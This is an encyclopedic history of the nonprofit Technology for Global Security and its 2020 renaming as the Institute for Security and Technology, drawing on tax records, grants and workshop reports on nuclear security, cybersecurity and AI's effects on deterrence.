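# How Technology for Global Security was founded and became the Institute for Security and Technology

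## The founding of Technology for Global Security, 2015 to 2016

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a nonprofit think tank in Oakland, California, with a second presence in Washington, D.C. It brings together engineers, companies and government officials to work on security problems that new technology creates or might help to solve. Its three current portfolios are cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, and strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis. Its chief executive is Philip Reiner, a former White House official. IST is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law, so it pays no income tax and its donors can deduct their gifts. It took in about $3.6 million in 2024, according to its page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns. Until July 30, 2020, it was called Technology for Global Security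 (T4GS, later Tech4GS). It began with a single project, a contest to design a better way of keeping track of nuclear weapons.

### Perry, Shultz and the nuclear summits

The group took its inspiration from William Perry, US secretary of defense from 1994 to 1997, and George Shultz, secretary of state under Ronald Reagan. Both had settled at Stanford University, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute lists Perry as a senior fellow at its Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and Shultz as a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank on the same campus.

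In office, Perry had overseen the dismantling of almost 10,000 American and former Soviet nuclear weapons and helped Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine eliminate their stockpiles. He thought then that the worst legacy of the Cold War was disappearing. By 2009, he thought the effort had stalled and even gone backwards, according to *Perry* (2009), a local news report by Palo Alto Online. In 2006, Perry and Shultz had joined Henry Kissinger, another former secretary of state, and former senator Sam Nunn in a campaign to warn the public about nuclear weapons and work toward eliminating them. Palo Alto Online calls the campaign the Nuclear Security Initiative, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded, calls it the Nuclear Security Project.

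In a discussion with Nunn that Georgia Tech reported, Perry agreed that terrorists could eventually get fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He wanted the United States, Russia and other nuclear states to set up a joint working group to counter this threat.

Governments discussed this problem at the Nuclear Security Summits, which President Obama launched in 2010. The last summit met in Washington on March 31 and April 1, 2016. *DNN Sentinel* (2016), a newsletter of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, describes a preparatory exercise called Apex Gold. Its participants talked through a nuclear terrorism scenario and toured Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory about an hour from Palo Alto. When the last summit ended, no further meeting of leaders was scheduled.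 Technology for Global Security made its first announcement six days later.

### The legal formation

By then the organization had formally existed for about half a year. The best evidence is a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, to "Technology for Global Security Incorporated", care of a lawyer at the firm Cooley in Palo Alto. In it, the IRS recognized the group as a 501(c)(3) public charity, the kind that draws much of its support from the general public or from government. The tax exemption took effect on October 13, 2015.

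The corporation was very probably formed that day, though this is an inference from how the IRS sets exemption dates. According to the agency's *Form 1023*, a page about the application for exemption, an organization that applies within 27 months of the end of the month in which it was formed may receive an exemption reaching back to its formation date. One that applies later may receive it only from the filing date. If October 13, 2015 were a late filing date, the group would have been formed in June 2013 or earlier, and no other evidence suggests it is that old. Cause IQ's *Institute for Security and Technology*, an entry in a commercial database of nonprofits, gives 2015 as the year of formation. The articles of incorporation would show the exact day.

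The date stamp on the public copy of the IRS letter is illegible. The month comes from a charity lookup page, *Institute for Security and Technology*, which reproduces IRS data and lists a ruling date of February 2016. The same page also describes the organization as "established" in that month, which confuses the approval with the thing approved. (It is careless elsewhere too, giving the group a November fiscal year when the IRS letter has December 31.)

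The group's 2016 finances are a second sign that it was active in 2015. According to ProPublica, it spent $29,236 more than it took in during 2016 and still had net assets of $23,553 at the end of that year. Barring some accounting adjustment, it must have entered January 2016 with about $52,800, which means it received money within weeks of its formation.

### The four co-founders

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Key Advisors and Founding Allies* lists four co-founders of Technology for Global Security. Devabhaktuni Srikrishna is an engineer who founded Tropos Networks, a maker of city-wide Wi-Fi equipment, and was its chief technology officer. Suzanne Saunders Shaw was a lead news anchor at the NBC and ABC television stations in San Francisco and won a DuPont award and four Emmys for reporting. Chris Boskin worked in magazine publishing and marketing, including at *The New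 Yorker* and the Hearst Corporation. Peter Carpenter is a businessman and nonprofit leader who sits on the President's Council of the United Religions Initiative, an interfaith network.

As IST describes them, none of the four had a career in nuclear policy or government. People around them had that expertise. The other advisors and allies listed on the same page include James Goodby, a former US ambassador, and Sam Araki, a former Lockheed executive who worked on CORONA, the first American spy satellites.

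Srikrishna did have a history with the subject. In January 2008, Srikrishna, the investor Thomas Tisch and the Tropos co-founder Narasimha Chari gave a talk documented in CISAC's *Reliably Detecting Nuclear Weapons in Transit* (2008). The talk was about detection portals, the drive-through scanners that check cargo for smuggled uranium. The speakers argued that an adversary could defeat the sensor, for instance by shielding the uranium or splitting it into small portions, or could avoid the scanner by travelling by private jet, sailboat or cruise ship. They proposed portals that combined several kinds of sensor, so that a trick against one would not work against the rest, and estimated how many such portals it would take to ring cities and military bases.

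Even a good portal works only after the material has left its vault. The 2016 contest focused on the theft itself. Its promoters also wrote of "countermeasures and loopholes", the same terms used in the 2008 talk, so Srikrishna may well have shaped the idea, though no document shows whose idea it was.

The April 2016 announcement does not mention Philip Reiner. *Philip Reiner*, his current staff biography at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), calls him a co-founder of IST. The omission is limited evidence against his being a founder, because the announcement also leaves out Shaw, Boskin and Carpenter. The only co-founder it names is Srikrishna, who supplied its one quotation. Still, nothing from 2016 places Reiner in the group at its launch. IST also describes the other four as co-founders of Technology for Global Security, but Reiner as co-founder of the Institute for Security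 and Technology, the same corporation under its later name.

### The Nuclear Security Grand Challenge

On April 7, 2016, Technology for Global Security (2016) announced from Palo Alto that it would lead a one-year competition, the Nuclear Security Grand Challenge. Its fullest account of the problem was *The Global Nuclear Security Grand Challenge* (2016), published on the website of the Arms Control Association, a Washington nonprofit. Contestants were to design a system that would let a country, or a company holding weapons-usable material, verify in real time that all its nuclear weapons and weapons-usable material remained in its control. The system also had to help recover anything that went missing, and to do both confidentially.

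Confidentiality makes the problem hard. A transmitter on every warhead would show immediately whether the whole arsenal was in place, but it would also show anyone who broke into the network where each warhead was.

The organizers credited the summits with progress. Since 2010, governments had removed highly enriched uranium equivalent to 130 nuclear weapons, and 14 countries had given up all their nuclear materials. But the organizers wrote that no country could track all of its weapons and material in real time. Their main example was the American system, LANMAS (Local Area Nuclear Material Accountability System). Staff at 18 US sites enter their balances of weapons and material into its database once a day and must account for all material every two months. The organizers warned that in other countries, weeks or months might pass before anyone noticed a loss.

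Their best evidence was an accident in August 2007, when the US Air Force discovered that it had misplaced six thermonuclear weapons for 36 hours. Its procedures required several people to check the weapons independently, but the checks failed. More frequent paperwork would not obviously have helped, which is an argument for a system that senses where an object is without relying on someone's report.

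States had reason to resist such a system because they feared that a live tracking network would leak. To protect shipments from ambush, those who moved fissile material kept route information off computer networks and confirmed a delivery to officials only days after it happened. These precautions also lengthened the time it would take officials to learn that an ambush had succeeded. The Arms Control Association text describes how the system could address both problems by keeping each item's location secret as long as the item stayed where its owner expected it to be. If the item turned up anywhere else, the system would reveal the new location only to the officials responsible for recovering it.

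The organizers thought a complete, live inventory would also be useful after an attack. Terrorists who had set off one bomb could threaten to set off more, and a government with such an inventory could tell whether they were bluffing. An unnoticed theft could also lead to retaliation against the wrong country, starting a war before anyone knew where the bomb came from. The organizers quoted Benjamin Rhodes, a deputy national security advisor to Obama, who had said in 2010 that the United States would use its nuclear deterrent to hold states accountable for passing material to terrorists.

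A threat could be confidently dismissed as a bluff only if every state with weapons or material ran the system and shared the result, because one country's inventory can show only that its own stockpile is complete. Even then, the system would miss material that had disappeared before it was in use.

The contest had three phases. The public would comment on the problem statement, contestants would develop their designs, and the submissions would then go to open peer review. A panel would choose who advanced at the end of each phase. Work was to begin on May 1, 2016, with final entries due on May 1, 2017. Teams could keep their designs private until they submitted them. The group also promised conferences and workshops during the contest.

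Perry agreed to chair the judges. Technology for Global Security had four more confirmed names, which brought the panel to the lower end of the five to seven it wanted:

- Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor emeritus and winner of the 2015 Turing Award, had invented public-key cryptography with Whitfield Diffie. That technique lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key.
- Roger Howsley was executive director of the World Institute for Nuclear Security, a professional body for people who guard nuclear sites. WINS (2016), as the institute abbreviates itself, carried the announcement on its own site and urged readers to take part.
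- KR Sridhar was founder and chief executive of the energy company Bloom Energy.
- Bethany Goldblum worked in nuclear engineering at the University of California, Berkeley.

The organizers had two models. One was the competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in which the US government invited cryptographers around the world to submit ciphers and attack one another's. The other was the DARPA Grand Challenge, the Pentagon research agency's desert race for driverless cars. The organizers concluded that open review by many outsiders finds weaknesses that a closed government program would miss. They argued that scientists in secret programs know only their own part of the work and that officials avoid risk.

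The comparison omits that the sponsor in both cases was a government agency with its own budget, and that the government could adopt the AES winner as its own standard. Technology for Global Security stressed that it had no government sponsor. That gave it a claim to neutrality among nuclear states, but also meant that a winning design would have had no customer. The states that would have to install it were already refusing real-time tracking for fear of leaks.

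### The prize money

The headline of the April announcement was for a "$1 million" challenge, but according to the text, that was the amount the group hoped to raise for prizes. The group reported revenue of $55,050 for 2016 on Form 990-EZ, the short version of the yearly public return that US nonprofits file, according to ProPublica. Donors had contributed $65,050, but the group had a net loss of $10,000 on fundraising events. Its expenses were $84,286. At the end of December it had $23,553 left, a little over 2 percent of the planned prize, with four months to go before entries were due.

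Revenue rose to $188,267 the next year. Even if all donations from 2016 and 2017 had gone into the prize, the fund would have reached about a quarter of its target. Outside backers might have pledged prize money that never passed through the group's accounts, but there is no sign of that.

There is also no public record of a winner, a finalist or a payment. IST's current list of past successes does not include the contest. The Grand Challenge most likely lapsed before anyone won it, probably for lack of prize money, but no document confirms either guess.

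### Three founding years

IST has since dated its own founding in three ways. The Institute for Security and Technology's *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020), the July 30 post that announced the new name, dates the founders' start to "four years ago", or 2016. This most naturally refers to the public launch on April 7, although the tax ruling in February fits equally well.

In the opening letter of the Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2022*, Reiner wrote that the organization began "seven years ago". Counting back from 2022 gives 2015, the year of the incorporation. But the report also shows the cover of a publication dated March 2023, so Reiner may have been counting from that spring, which would give 2016 and make the two texts agree.

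The third date, 2017, is harder to explain. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) referred to "its founding in 2017" when it announced two new research centers in September 2026, one of them named after Perry and Shultz. The same announcement looked back on the institute's "first decade", which fits a founding in 2015 or 2016 slightly better. The 2017 date cannot refer to the legal founding, because by that January the corporation was more than a year old, had its tax exemption and had announced an international contest.

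According to the announcement, IST's cybersecurity work grew partly out of a coalition formed in 2017 against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website with traffic until it fails. Revenue also more than tripled that year. IST has not explained why it now counts from 2017. One plausible inference is that it chose the year in which it began to resemble its present form, with Reiner in charge and a program wider than nuclear security.

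Who counts as a founder depends partly on when the organization began. Reiner's title is easy to justify if it began in 2017. If it began in October 2015, Reiner would need to have taken part before or around the launch, and no document found so far from those first months shows this.

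## Work under Philip Reiner and the first name, 2017 to mid-2020

Before he ran Technology for Global Security, Philip Reiner worked for a defense contractor, the Pentagon and the White House. He spent several years at Raytheon Space and Airborne Systems, in units working on electronic warfare, remote sensing and vision systems, according to his biography at the Institute for Security and Technology. He then joined the Pentagon's policy office as a civil servant, where, according to Tech Policy Press, he received a medal for exceptional civilian service.

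He next joined the National Security Council staff, which advises the president on foreign and defense policy. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, he spent a total of three years as director for Pakistan and then senior advisor for Afghanistan and Pakistan. He then became President Obama's senior director for South Asia, a region with two nuclear-armed rivals, India and Pakistan.

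### When Reiner arrived

It is not clear when Reiner took over the group. The Cipher Brief's biography of him, written after he left the White House, does not mention Technology for Global Security. A biography from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls him the group's executive director. Neither biography is dated, but the second presumably describes a time before the name change in July 2020, which suggests only that he had taken over by then.

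On February 1, 2018, Peter Hayes, director of the Nautilus Institute, which studies nuclear risks, thanked Reiner and Deborah Gordon of Stanford's Preventive Defense Project in *Reducing the Risk That Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018). This acknowledgment is the earliest dated evidence connecting Reiner with the group's collaborators. Eight months later, Technology for Global Security, Nautilus and the Preventive Defense Project held a workshop on the same subject. The earliest dated document found so far that names Reiner alongside the group is a workshop report of May 6, 2019, which gives him no title. The tax data for 2019 list him as chief executive.

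He was therefore probably involved by early 2018 and was certainly there by 2019. An arrival in 2017 would fit IST's later choice of that year as its founding date, but no document dated 2017 confirms it. He may have worked there part-time at first, because the Observer Research Foundation lists a second post for him at a consultancy, AETOS Strategy & Advisory.

### From a contest to a convener

The group was changing direction by February 2017, while its Grand Challenge was still officially open. Late that month, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and International Security*, the group held an event at the Palo Alto headquarters of Cooley, the law firm that had received its tax letter. The forecaster Paul Saffo, the technology journalist John Markoff and the lawyer Randy Sabett discussed how much of the talk about artificial intelligence was hyperbole and what the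 real risks were. In May, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hosted a second workshop, on AI's possible effects on broader society.

Workshops like these suited a group with little money because they needed only a borrowed room and willing participants. The contest had required a million dollars for prizes.

The first large project of the new kind was about distributed denial-of-service attacks. On April 25, 2017, the Hewlett Foundation, a California charity with a cybersecurity program, awarded the group $100,000 over nine months for what it called "the creation of a new coalition" of companies, academics and others, who would work out what government and industry should do about the attacks. This grant is the best contemporary evidence for the 2017 coalition that IST now counts among its early work, though the coalition was still a plan when the grant was awarded. When the foundation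 awarded another $200,000 over 24 months on June 2, 2018, it described a coalition that the group would now expand.

The Institute for Security and Technology describes the project more modestly. It calls the coalition informal and says that it worked to supplement communities already fighting the attacks. It held workshops at the Hoover Institution's offices in Washington in September 2017 and at the Hewlett Foundation in Menlo Park in November 2017. It also helped officials at three federal agencies respond to Executive Order 13800, in which President Trump called for action against botnets, the networks of hijacked devices behind many such attacks.

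The group learned from network engineers that the tools to stop most of the damage already existed. Smaller internet providers lacked the money and staff to use them, and much of the technical guidance was only in English. So the group built an online library of guidance and trained software to translate it into Mandarin, Spanish and French. Another workshop, on building defenses into network hardware, went less well, and the organizers concluded that their questions had been "much too broad". IST dates the project from 2017 to 2021, so some of this work may have come after the name change.

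Jonathan Reiber, a former chief strategy officer for cyber policy at the Pentagon, took up the wider problem of cooperation between companies and government. In April 2018, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2018) announced a talk by Reiber, by then one of the group's senior advisors, and described the group as a "think-do tank". The group and a Berkeley research center published his paper, *A Public, Private War*, in 2019. Reiber wanted technology companies to state in their terms of service when they would cut off a person, company or country from their products during a cyber conflict. He also urged the government to spend more on existing channels for sharing information with the companies.

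### Artificial intelligence at Livermore

In 2018 the group returned to AI, working with the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), the policy institute of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory. The two held a roundtable on AI and human decision-making on June 29. According to the summary, Technology for Global Security's *Roundtable Discussion* (2018), published on November 28, attendees included academics, research scientists, venture capitalists, and people from industry and civil society.

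The larger meeting took place between those dates, on September 20 and 21, 2018. Policymakers, scholars, technical experts and company representatives discussed whether the US government should change its approach to nuclear deterrence and strategic stability because of AI. In the reading list, *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*, Loss (2018) asked them to look ahead to the end of the 2020s.

The participants disagreed about how much had already changed. Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) reported in their summary, *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, that some thought an AI arms race had begun. Others thought the danger was exaggerated, because neural networks made mistakes, their data were unreliable, and nobody could trace how a system had reached its answer. Throughout the meeting, participants discussed the gap between what AI might do for armed forces and what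 it was ready to do in 2018.

The argument about deterrence depended less on how well AI worked. A nuclear state deters attack because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. AI that sifts images from satellites and drones could help an enemy find those weapons. Precise conventional missiles could then destroy most of them, and better missile defenses might stop the rest. A state that feared such an attack would have reason to ready its forces to launch at the first warning, which leaves less time to recognize a false alarm. The participants did not think any country could carry out such a strike yet, but a government's belief that its rival might try could be enough to destabilize a crisis.

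Workshop participants thought it highly unlikely that leaders would knowingly let an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. According to the summary, whether automated systems would always do what people wanted was a question for films like *Dr. Strangelove* and beyond the workshop's scope. Participants also doubted that arms control could help, because most AI has civilian uses, which would make limits on its military uses nearly impossible for inspectors to verify.

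The report followed on February 13, 2019. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Military*, it drew on the June and September meetings. Its subtitle, *Forever Altering Strategic Stability*, is bolder than the workshop summary. Gasser and colleagues wrote in that summary that it was too early to judge the long-term effects definitively. That October, Zachary Davis of CGSR based an article on the report in *PRISM*, a journal of the National Defense University. In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Davis (2019) separated uses of AI that matter mainly in battle, such as guiding drones, from those that could shift the balance between great powers, such as locating an opponent's missiles.

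The 2017 events had covered what AI was and what it might do to society. From 2018, after the Livermore workshop, the organization's AI work focused on how AI might affect decisions about nuclear weapons, and Reiner has continued to work on that question. In a September 2026 podcast episode, *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, Reiner and Panda (2026) discussed what AI could do to nuclear command in all nine nuclear-armed states.

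### Social media and false alarms

The workshop that grew out of Hayes's paper met less than three weeks after the one at Livermore. Technology for Global Security convened it with the Nautilus Institute and the Preventive Defense Project, a Stanford program that William Perry directed. The MacArthur Foundation paid for it, and the Hewlett Foundation lent a conference room. Technology for Global Security's report, *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), dates the meeting to October 10, 2018. The introduction to the Nautilus Institute's edition, published under the same title, gives October 20, but that was a Saturday, so October 10 is more likely. Both editions came out on January 8, 2019. The participants included emergency responders and people who worked on social media. They met under the Chatham House Rule (people may repeat what they heard but not who said it),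 and neither edition names them.

The organizers wanted to know how a nuclear-armed state should treat social media posts that might be true, mistaken or planted by an enemy. They counted six episodes in the Asia-Pacific between August 2017 and January 2018 in which social media played a part in a nuclear confrontation. Three involved signs that the United States might be about to attack North Korea. In the other three, posts amplified false alarms of a nuclear attack.

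A president would have very little time to sort this out. A missile can arrive 10 to 30 minutes after launch, depending on where it comes from. The organizers estimated that at least 13 minutes would pass while satellites and radar detected the launch, officers assessed it and the president reached a decision. Ordering and launching a response would take at least four to eight more. The organizers assumed that no commander would act on posts alone, though they admitted this might be wrong. They feared that posts could tip an ambiguous reading from "no attack underway" to "possible attack".

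Their main finding was that people, organizations and even states may start using social media to try to provoke nuclear attacks, and that some of the posts will reach officers who assess warnings or command weapons. They called this conclusion "unavoidable", which is too strong. Their evidence, from campaigns against vaccines, antisemitism online, and gang and terrorist violence, showed that posts can stir up crowds, but not that they can sway a trained officer who also has radar data.

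The participants looked for "circuit breakers" that could stop escalation as they worked through four imagined crises: between the United States and North Korea, India and Pakistan, NATO and Russia, and China and the United States over Taiwan. Direct talks between people who trusted each other helped in all four, as did anything that slowed events down. Some other ideas were stranger, such as exchanging hostages to show good faith.

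In the NATO and Russia scenario, they proposed a new international body that would only check sensor data and send it to all sides. Hayes had already argued in February for an independent global early warning system, and the workshop developed that idea. One participant who worked on social media raised the more immediate problem that a company that spotted a dangerous post might not know whom to tell.

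### Nuclear command, control and communications

The same three partners held a broader meeting at the Hoover Institution on January 22 and 23, 2019, again with MacArthur money. It covered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems through which a state controls its nuclear weapons. The synthesis report of May 6, 2019, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), refers to fifty experts in its introduction, but an appendix lists about 30 experts plus observers from government agencies. The two figures agree if about 20 observers came, though the appendix also reads like a plan written before the event.

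The conveners asked how these systems affect strategic stability around the world. During the Cold War, a command system that could survive an attack discouraged a first strike by making retaliation nearly certain, but a fragile one could invite a first strike, since destroying it might leave the weapons it controlled without orders.

Scholars knew the American system much better than the others. Hayes counted fifteen systems worth studying: those of the nine nuclear-armed states, those of five NATO members with a role in delivering nuclear weapons, and the one that South Africa had dismantled. The workshop covered ten of them. Participants found that there were no common standards for how well such systems should perform, and that states were modernizing them from very different starting points. The United States had more than a hundred component systems, many of them decades old, while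 China was adding new technology to a much simpler design.

The main conclusion was that states should stop treating NC3 as a purely national matter, because their systems would interact in a crisis and shared many weaknesses. Participants warned that growing complexity made accidents more likely, and said some systems might have to become simpler. They also wanted governments to reconsider letting one person order a nuclear launch without consulting anyone. Hayes suggested better hotlines and an international code of conduct, and the hotline idea later became the institute's CATALINK project.

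Cooperation would be difficult. The participants recalled that the United States had tried and failed to share permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. Since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two countries had been unable to discuss the matter. The scholars worked from outside the secret systems they described, and Hayes and colleagues called their report "the first, not the last word".

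The workshop produced 29 specialist papers and, later that year, a podcast. Reiner and Hayes hosted *The Fourth Leg*, whose name treats NC3 as an addition to the three "legs" of the American nuclear arsenal: bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the first season covered the modernization of NC3 and the systems of particular countries. Several episodes had the same subjects as the workshop papers. One, which the institute dates to October 17, 2019, featured Daryl Press, who had written for the workshop on how NC3 could make crises less stable. According to the podcast directory podm8, episodes ran through the autumn of 2019, stopped after November 21, and resumed on May 14, 2020, eleven weeks before the group changed its name.

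### Money and the board

The group stayed small while it did all this, but its income grew every year, according to ProPublica:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $188,267 | $386,886 | $484,328 |
| Expenses | $126,362 | $245,751 | $411,304 |
| Net assets at year's end | $85,457 | $226,592 | $347,183 |
| Executive pay | not listed | $1,540 | $137,973 |
| Other salaries | not listed | $102,336 | $44,084 |

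Nearly all of the revenue came from contributions. The first Hewlett grant equaled more than half of 2017 revenue. If the group recorded all of the second grant in 2018, that grant made up about half of that year's revenue. The cybersecurity project may therefore have kept the organization going while it built up its work on AI and nuclear command.

Reiner's pay first appears in the data for 2019, when he received all of the $137,973 in executive pay, a third of the group's spending. The 2018 figures do not show whether he worked for little or no pay that year or his pay was counted among the other salaries.

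The board members' names also first appear in the 2019 data. Michael McNerney was chair, and the other directors were Gordon, Les Dewitt, Dan Berkenstock, TJ Rylander, Heather Richman and Jason Kichen. None of the four co-founders of Technology for Global Security was on the board, so control had passed to other people within about four years. Gordon, who was also treasurer, had signed the NC3 report that May on behalf of the Preventive Defense Project, one of the group's two main partners in its nuclear work.

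## The change of name in July 2020

In February 2020, the Hewlett Foundation awarded Technology for Global Security $400,000 over 24 months, twice as much as the foundation's previous grant to the group. The two earlier grants had paid for the coalition against denial-of-service attacks. The foundation classed this one as general program support and wrote that it came "at a critical juncture in the growth of the organization". On July 30, the group announced that it was relaunching as the Institute for Security and Technology.

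### The reasons for the relaunch

In the relaunch post, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that in 2019 it had asked its partners in industry, government and civil society what they needed most from it. It reported that they wanted three things: more trusted venues for serious discussion; the right experts in the room, "not just the same groups of people"; and follow-through to take important causes from a first idea to implementation.

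IST did not say how many partners it had asked or how, so the consultation is weak evidence of what the partners wanted. The first two answers also describe what the group was already doing. It had been running closed workshops for two years and had brought emergency responders and social media workers into a discussion of nuclear warning. The request for follow-through was harder to meet. Most of the group's projects had ended with a report, and the Grand Challenge, its most ambitious attempt to get something built, had apparently lapsed. In the post, IST admitted to "utter failures" but did not name any.

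The organization said it changed its name mainly because it had outgrown its "loose structure built around specific problems" and wanted permanent divisions that could take on whatever problems its partners brought. Its revenue rose 43 percent in 2020, to $691,948, but it had only six employees that year, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit tax returns.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) gave a second reason for the change at an online launch event on August 4, saying it would let the group address a broader range of problems. But the range was already broad in 2019, when the MacArthur Foundation's grant page *Technology for Global Security* listed artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and nuclear catastrophe as the group's concerns.

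COVID-19 played a smaller part in IST's explanation. IST wrote that the pandemic "only confirms our conviction" that technologists and policymakers needed a trusted go-between, because neither could manage such crises alone. It said it had consulted its partners before the pandemic began.

In the post, IST did not explain the wording of its new name. The old name may have become too narrow. "Technology for Global Security" suggests using technology to improve security, which suited a contest to design a tracking system. By 2020, much of the group's work was about dangers that technology creates, and "Security and Technology" covers both kinds of work. "Institute" was not an obvious choice, since IST wrote that it was more than a think tank and that there was "no clear label" for what it was building.

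A week after the post, the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) named the seven members of a new Strategic Advisory Board. They included Joseph Votel, a retired general who had led US Central Command; Sarah Sewall, a former under secretary of state; and Eliot Cohen, dean of a school of international studies in Washington. They were distinguished experts of the usual kind. The launch event had a more varied group of speakers, with Votel and Sewall appearing alongside Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist, and Lauren Buitta, founder of the group Girl Security.

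### The three functional divisions

IST divided itself by type of work. The Policy Lab would do research with partners and write recommendations for officials and technology leaders, and plans for carrying them out. Its subjects were cybersecurity and information warfare, technology's effects on democracy, nuclear security, and AI's role in national security.

At the Tech Works, engineers and national security specialists would work together to turn the Lab's recommendations into prototypes. The Institute for Security and Technology's June 2021 fundraising brochure, *Outpacing Emerging Global Security Risks*, adds product managers and venture capitalists to this group.

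The Network for Global Security, which kept the last three words of the old name, was the web of contacts the other divisions relied on. It was also responsible for giving people places to meet, in person or online. The examples in IST's brochure ranged from a six-person clinic with a cybersecurity expert to a Zoom workshop for 100 people on the future of democracy.

Under IST's plan, a problem would pass through all three divisions. A company or government agency would bring it to IST, and the Network would find the experts and a place for them to meet. The Policy Lab would work out what should be done, and the Tech Works would build a prototype. IST was vaguer about what would happen next. The Cybil Portal's directory of cybersecurity organizations still describes the three divisions in its entry *Institute for Security and Technology (IST)*. According to the entry, the Tech Works would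 "spin out technical solutions", so IST may have meant to hand its prototypes to a company or another outside body.

### How far the Tech Works operated

Only CATALINK, a secure device for leaders to talk to each other in a nuclear crisis, clearly fits this description. It grew out of expert discussions, including the 2019 workshop on nuclear command, and was meant to produce working hardware. But it was older than the division. In 2019, the MacArthur Foundation gave Technology for Global Security $50,000 for a four-month project exploring a new crisis communications system. CATALINK may have been the model for the Tech Works rather than its first product.

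It was also a small part of the budget at first. In its tax returns, as republished by Siviq, IST sorted its program spending by subject and not by division:

| Program spending | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet security | $195,992 | $502,000 |
| Digital threats to democracy | $73,497 | $83,448 |
| CATALINK and nuclear weapons | $34,299 | $200,291 |
| Other programs | none listed | $40,259 |
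| Total | $303,788 | $825,998 |

CATALINK and nuclear weapons made up 11 percent of program spending in 2020 and 24 percent in 2021. The share spent on engineering was smaller, because the same line covers research on nuclear command systems. In the June 2021 brochure, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that more than 50 experts had taken part in CATALINK, but it was still asking donors for money to hire a technical lead. In September 2026, the institute listed a "blueprint" for CATALINK among its past successes, but not a working system.

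The brochure mentions one other technical project, the translation of research on denial-of-service attacks, which also began under the old name.

On its tax return for 2020, the year of the reorganization, IST reported no significant new programs and no significant changes to how it ran existing ones, according to Siviq. A small charity may not consider those answers carefully, but IST had six employees, so three separate departments would have had two people each. The Tech Works was probably a name for one kind of activity, carried on mainly through CATALINK, rather than a department with its own staff and budget. By the time of its 2023 return, IST had replaced the functional divisions with thematic pillars.

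### The same corporation

IST was legally a continuation of Technology for Global Security. At the launch event it celebrated its "evolution", but two days later, when it announced its advisory board, it called itself "brand new".

The clearest evidence that Technology for Global Security became the Institute for Security and Technology is their shared tax number, 47-5677755. It appears on the IRS letter that granted Technology for Global Security its tax exemption, and the Institute gives it to donors today. In its 2020 tax return, republished by Siviq, the organization also stated that it had changed its name. It reported a change to its governing documents that year, as a new legal name would require, but gave no date, so the legal change may have come somewhat before or after the public one on July 30.

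IST kept using Technology for Global Security's tax exemption, whereas a new charity would have needed its own. IST's 2023 tax return, also on Siviq, dates the exemption to February 25, 2016. That is probably the day the IRS issued its ruling, since the exemption was retroactive to October 2015.

ProPublica has the organization's tax returns for every year from 2016 to 2024, so the filings have no gap either. The net assets the organization reported for the start of 2020 match those for the end of 2019 to the dollar. According to Cause IQ, the IRS received the 2019 return on November 10, 2020, after the relaunch.

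Most of the people stayed too. Reiner was chief executive in both 2019 and 2020, and six of the seven other directors listed for 2019 were still there in 2020. The earliest dated document found so far that names Reiner as chief executive is a September 10, 2019 press release from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), which announced a joint project with the group on digital threats to democracy. IST continued that project after the change of name.

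The seventh, Les DeWitt, moved to the new advisory board. In its announcement, the Institute for Security and Technology called him a co-founder of Technology for Global Security, in addition to the four co-founders listed on its page of founding allies. This means at least one founder was still a director in 2019. DeWitt was also a senior advisor to Martin Hellman, the cryptographer who had agreed to judge the 2016 contest and who now joined the advisory board too.

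### Old work under a new name

After the relaunch, IST put its new name on some of its older work. In the summary at the top of its library page for *AI and the Military*, it credits "IST" with workshops held in 2018, before it took that name. Further down the page, it correctly names Technology for Global Security as the convener.

The Hewlett Foundation also now lists its February 2020 grant under the Institute for Security and Technology, although its description of the grant begins with the old name. A nearly identical description lower on the page uses the new name. None of this is false, because the corporation is the same, but anyone who searches for the 2018 workshops under IST's name will miss documents from the time. IST itself still uses the old name on its page of founding allies, where it calls people co-founders of Technology for Global Security.

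The relaunch also led to another founding year being reported. Two company profiles titled *Institute for Security and Technology (IST)*, one on village.do and one on BounceWatch, refer to IST's "foundation in 2020", though the village.do profile also gives 2015 as the date founded.

The two profiles are not independent evidence, because they share the same wording and their opening sentences match the standard description that IST attaches to its announcements. Both sites probably copied text that IST had written, so the 2020 date may have come from IST itself. The organization took its current name in 2020 but was founded earlier, as Technology for Global Security.

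### From Palo Alto to Oakland

Technology for Global Security issued its first announcement from Palo Alto in April 2016, and its tax letter went to its law firm there. Neither document proves that the group had an office in the city.

The MacArthur Foundation's 2019 grant page is the earliest evidence that Technology for Global Security was in Oakland. The page still has the old name, which suggests that nobody has updated it since the relaunch. The organization therefore very likely moved there between April 2016 and the end of 2019, before it changed its name.

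Siviq also lists Oakland for the 2017 return, but it lists that return under a name the group adopted three years later, so the city may also be a later one. When CNAS announced the joint project in September 2019, it said only that the group was in the Bay Area. The move may have followed the change of leadership, since the 2020 return lists Reiner, in Oakland, as the keeper of the organization's books.

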